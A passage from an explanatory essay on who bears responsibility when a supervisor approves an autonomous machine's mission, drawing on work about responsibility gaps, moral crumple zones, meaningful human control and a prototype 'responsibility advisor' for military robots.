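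Legal liability varies between countries. An employer often has to compensate people its staff negligently injure at work, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if nobody was careless. Many countries also compensate injured workers regardless of fault. The person who signed the form often doesn't have to pay, but a court might use the form as evidence of what the supervisor knew.

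The supervisor's signature contributes most to her duty to give an account. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024) describes accountability as a backward-looking form of responsibility, in which people explain their actions to a forum that can hold them to account, such as an inquiry or a court. The supervisor can take on this duty in advance by agreeing to explain, whatever happens, what she knew and why she let the patrol start. She cannot take on blame in the same way, because writing "I accept all blame" on the form would not make someone else's mistake with the pallet hers.

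A machine cannot answer for a decision, although it can supply a log. In 2018, United Nations experts on autonomous weapons adopted the principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" and said that it should apply throughout a weapon's life cycle. The principle does not settle whether some person always deserves the blame.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is accountable for what a machine does. It is fair to blame a person for a machine's actions only if she had enough control over it, which requires some ability to predict its behaviour. If the machine changes its own behaviour through learning, its operator and manufacturer may both be unable to predict what it will do. Nor does it make sense to blame the machine, because it is not a moral agent. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

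Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons. The ethics of war requires that somebody be responsible if a war crime occurs. In his view, if a fully autonomous robot committed one, holding its commander responsible would be unjust to both the commander and the victims. He concluded that using such robots is unethical.

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that people can close the responsibility gap by deliberately accepting responsibility before the mission. They also require that the machine's ethical rules be explicit enough for people to inspect, that the machine not change them during a mission, and that the operator be told of any change before the next mission.

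This reply depends mainly on the restrictions. An operator who can read the robot's rules can predict much of what it will do as long as they stay fixed, whether or not she signs anything, and signing would not help her predict anything if the robot rewrote its rules on the way. Even fixed rules leave part of the gap open, because a robot has to recognise a situation before it can apply a rule to it. The waste-store rover's rule about drums is easy to read, but nobody can tell from its vision software which drum it will mistake for a shadow.

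Wood (2026) replies that people can answer for a risk without predicting each outcome. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot know where every fragment will go, but he controls the grenade and answers for the risk of using it there. Similarly, a commander who sends out a weapon that can mistake a bulldozer for a tank answers for having taken that risk if it hits a bulldozer. In the invented figures used earlier, the rover gets stuck about five times a year. The supervisor can't foresee which patrols will strand it, but she knows that some will, and she can explain why the readings are worth that risk.

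This is a good answer for risks that the approver knew or should have known about. It is weaker for other risks, and for approvers who had little real choice.

### When the approver could not have done better

Suppose an engineer updated the rover's vision software over the weekend without telling anyone. On Tuesday the rover fails to recognise a drum that it had recognised every day for a year, and knocks it over. The supervisor accepted the risks listed on the form, but this was not one of them, and she would not have discovered it by asking the questions a reasonable person would ask. Her approval therefore does not make her responsible for the accident. The engineer may deserve the blame for not reporting the change. If the engineer had tested and reported it properly and the fault was still undetectable, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Somebody would still have to explain what happened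 and compensate anyone who was hurt.

Whether a lack of time excuses the supervisor depends on who caused it. If she had an hour, spent it on something else and signed at 8:59, the hurry was her own fault. If the form reached her at 8:58 and the manager did not allow late departures, the manager chose to run patrols that nobody had properly reviewed. The planners of the Global Hawk that taxied at 155 knots were closer to the second case, since they were working on five or more mission plans at once.

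An approver who was not free to refuse has a partial excuse. Arkin and colleagues discuss the military version, in which soldiers have to obey only lawful orders. After the Nuremberg trials, a soldier could not escape responsibility just by showing that he had followed orders. He also had to have believed that the act was permissible and that it was the only morally reasonable choice. By that standard, a supervisor who knows that the technician is still in aisle 3 should refuse to start the rover, even if she loses her job for it. But if her manager orders her to sign for an ordinary patrol with an ordinary risk, he bears most of the blame for taking that risk.

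In each of these cases, an inquiry that treated the signature as full acceptance of responsibility would hold the wrong person accountable.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the mistake of blaming the nearest human operator for an accident over which she had limited control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it, even if nobody intends this.

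One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it, because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room indicated this. The operators had to infer the amount of water from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much and shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error.

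Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that the headline left out the designers, who had built a control room that gave misleading information, and the managers, who had ignored a filter that kept clogging and cut corners on valve tests. An official at the regulator admitted that valve maintenance got too little attention. The case studies and press coverage she uses are good evidence that blame can fall on the nearest person, but they can't show how often it does. The official commission on the accident did find systemic problems, although it also stressed human failures.

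Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across an Arizona road in March 2018. US accident investigators found that the safety driver, who sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but she was the only one criminally punished for a failure to which her employer had contributed.

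An approval procedure creates a moral crumple zone if it makes someone the obvious person to blame without giving her the information, time or authority to prevent the harm. Before the first patrol, the waste store could check for this by listing possible accidents and what the supervisor could have noticed before each one. She could have noticed an outdated map from the line on the form about Friday, but she may have had no way to notice a worn motor bearing. In that case, the store should either make the maintenance team accountable for the bearing, or add the date of its last inspection to the form and let her refuse approval if the inspection is too old.

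Some approvers are rightly blamed. If a supervisor watched the driver leave the pallet in aisle 3 and had time to send someone to move it, but signed anyway, she had all the control she needed.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments on cars suggest that bystanders may judge the human more harshly when a person and a machine have both failed. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

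An approved mission with a bad plan looks much like the second case, because the planner makes a mistake and the supervisor misses it. If people judge her as they judged the drivers, they will give too little attention to the planner and the company that built it. But the drivers failed on the road when somebody was about to die, while the supervisor missed the mistake reading a page at a desk an hour earlier. People might be more forgiving of her because the danger was less obvious, or less forgiving because she had more time.

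A closer experiment would describe the pallet accident to several groups and change one detail for each, such as whether the form included the map's date, whether the supervisor had two minutes or an hour, and whether she could refuse. Participants would then rate how much blame each person deserved, including the engineer and the manager. If the ratings for the supervisor hardly changed when she had no power to refuse, that would be direct evidence of a crumple zone. The experiment would still measure how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should.

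### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have also tried to say what kind of control would make it fair to hold someone responsible. In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate about autonomous weapons but barely explained it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control, drawing on a theory of free will in which a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons.

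Under the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The reason for the rover's one-metre rule is to keep the drums intact. A rover that keeps its distance only from drums on its map follows the rule on most days, but it would run into a drum that someone had moved. It would track the reason better if it kept its distance from anything its sensors detected. The supervisor also cares about the cleaners, but a rover that cannot detect people cannot respond to that reason at all, so she has to respond to it herself by keeping the cleaners out.

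The tracing condition requires that what the system does can always be traced back to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation" who has a proper moral understanding of the system. A supervisor meets this condition if she knows what the rover can and can't do and understands that she may have to answer for the result, but not if she just clicked through the form.

The tracing condition is a weak test of approval because only "at least one" person has to meet it. If the engineer who designed the rover understands it thoroughly and accepts responsibility for it, the condition may be met even if the supervisor who approved the patrol understood nothing. The patrol would then be under meaningful human control without her approval having contributed to it. An organisation that relies on her approval needs to apply the condition to her in particular.

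### From a philosophical idea to a checklist

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make the idea usable by engineers. He reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, as well as related ideas such as certification, and derived nine principles:

- distinguish people close to the machine, such as its user, from those further away, such as designers and regulators
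- meet the tracing condition
- meet the tracking condition
- consider the whole system, including how its parts affect one another
- use the concept both to design systems and to evaluate them
- keep improving the machine and people's roles in the light of experience
- involve a broad range of the people concerned
- make clear who does what when a person and a machine share control
- provide backups for safety-critical functions

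The first and sixth principles are particularly useful after the pallet accident. The supervisor may learn to ask about deliveries, which Calvert calls proximal updating. The site could also change the procedure to treat the map as out of date after any delivery, which would be distal updating. The procedural change is more reliable because it still works when the supervisor is on holiday.

Other principles are easy to satisfy as a formality. A second signature on the same form would count as a backup, but it would not reveal the pallet. Calvert does not say how much an approver must know, and he expects specialists in each field to add such details. The principles synthesize earlier research, so they are better evidence of what researchers agree on than of what prevents accidents.

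Wood is more critical of the works that argue most strongly for human control, such as those of Article 36 and Human Rights Watch. He says they often don't specify what this control would look like in practice, and when they do, they sometimes ask for it over each attack. He calls this a ban in disguise, because it would rule out even missile defences already in use. He accepts that other researchers have since refined the idea, and credits Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven with giving it a solid philosophical grounding.

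He nevertheless rejects their tracking condition. In his example, a man sets his office thermostat and forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is coming and needs a warm room. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, but it is still under the man's control, and the failure is his. A defender of tracking could answer that the condition should apply to the man and the thermostat together, and that they did fail to respond. In practice, both views imply that if the rover can't detect cleaners, someone has to keep them out.

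Wood would instead have the commander control the weapon by setting limits before launch on the hardware, the place, the time and the kinds of target. For example, if a weapon confuses tanks with farm machinery, the commander might use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. Wood assumes that the commander is acting in good faith and knows the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. He thinks it is not enough for a person to press the button, because that person may not understand the machine or the situation. His demand for competence is close to the tracing condition, so he disagrees with Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven less than he seems to.

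Wood's most useful distinction for approvers is between systems that extend a person's will and systems to which people hand it over. An autonomous weapon can extend a commander's will, because the commander has to think through the mission before releasing the weapon. Software that recommends decisions often has the opposite effect, because people see the machine's answer first and tend to defer to it. Wood considers such software a possible threat to human control even when a person makes every final decision.

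An approved mission can both carry out the supervisor's decisions and hand some of them over to software. If she chooses the aisles, the limits and the acceptable risk, the rover carries out her decisions. If planning software chooses them and she only clicks "approve", she has handed over the decision before the rover moves. She could reduce that danger by writing down her own goal and limits before she opens the software's plan.

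### The responsibility advisor

Arkin and colleagues built a prototype "responsibility advisor" that would make this handover harder for missions involving lethal force. It is part of MissionLab, a program for planning robot missions, and works in five steps.

1. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
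3. The advisor displays, one at a time and in plain language, each obligation that authorises the robot to use force. The operator ticks a box to confirm awareness of it, then sees related cases from the news with the laws that applied.
4. It does the same for any prohibitions that are new or different since the operator's training.
5. The operator types a name to accept responsibility for the mission.

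The software then passes the obligations and prohibitions to a separate program, the ethical governor, which controls whether the robot may fire. The full design would also show how expert ethicists had judged similar missions. The explanations should cover why force is necessary, how the robot will identify a target and how it will keep its response proportionate.

Overriding the governor to permit a shot it has blocked is deliberately harder than stopping the robot from firing. Two authorised people must agree to the override, and the operator must read an explanation of each rule the shot may violate and tick it off. The system logs the override and reports it to higher authorities, including military lawyers and international bodies. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the option to permit a blocked shot. One operator can stop the robot from firing immediately,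 without reading anything first.

The waste store could copy that asymmetry. Anyone on shift could stop the rover, but opening a forbidden aisle would take two people and a log entry. The entry would record who widened the limits, which the signature on the original plan would not show.

For a feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and went through two missions based on real events. In one, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the advisor correctly displayed both the obligation to fire on such targets and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. Nobody tested whether an operator would understand the text or notice that the prohibition ruled out the attack the obligation seemed to require. Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments to compare decisions made with and without the advisor.

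The record it produces has the same limitation. It contains a verified identity, 12 ticked boxes and a typed name, all of which an operator could supply without reading the explanations. The manufacturer could also use each ticked box as evidence against her. The advisor could then create the crumple zone it was supposed to prevent, especially if the explanations omitted the fault that caused the harm.

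A better record would include the operator's answer to a prediction question, like the one suggested earlier for the rover's supervisor. Here she might have to say whether the robot would fire on fighters standing among the graves.

### Who else should sign

Arkin and colleagues hold the operator partly responsible, but they also want the people who write the rules of engagement, and those who translate them into software, to accept responsibility for the rules. Devitt's advance control directives would divide responsibility between manufacturer and commander in writing. The argument for dividing responsibility is that the people who make the early decisions often have more control over the outcome than the person who approves the mission. An inquiry into the pallet accident in the waste store might call all of these people.

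| Person | What they decided | What they should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Design engineer | How the rover responds to an obstacle | Why it tried to pass the pallet instead of turning back |
| Tester | Which situations to simulate | Whether any test included an object missing from the map |
| Person in charge of the map | When to update it | Why Monday's delivery was not on it |
| Site manager | The timetable and the supervisor's powers | Whether she had time to check and was free to refuse |
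| Supervisor | Whether this patrol should start | What she knew on Tuesday morning and why she approved |

The people involved may each blame the others. The engineer relied on the map, the person in charge of the map relied on the delivery office, and the supervisor relied on them all. Shifting blame is harder when each person is accountable for their own decisions than when everyone shares accountability equally. The tester, for example, cannot defend the choice of tests by pointing out that the supervisor signed the approval. One person, preferably somebody who made none of these decisions, should also collect everyone's accounts and look for tasks that nobody was assigned, such as, perhaps, telling the person in charge of the map about deliveries.

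Several people can share accountability without each being less to blame. If the engineer ignored a failed test and the supervisor ignored the pallet, both may be fully to blame. The technician should still receive his compensation only once. His employer can pay him first and settle with the manufacturer later, so that he doesn't have to wait for all five people to give their accounts.
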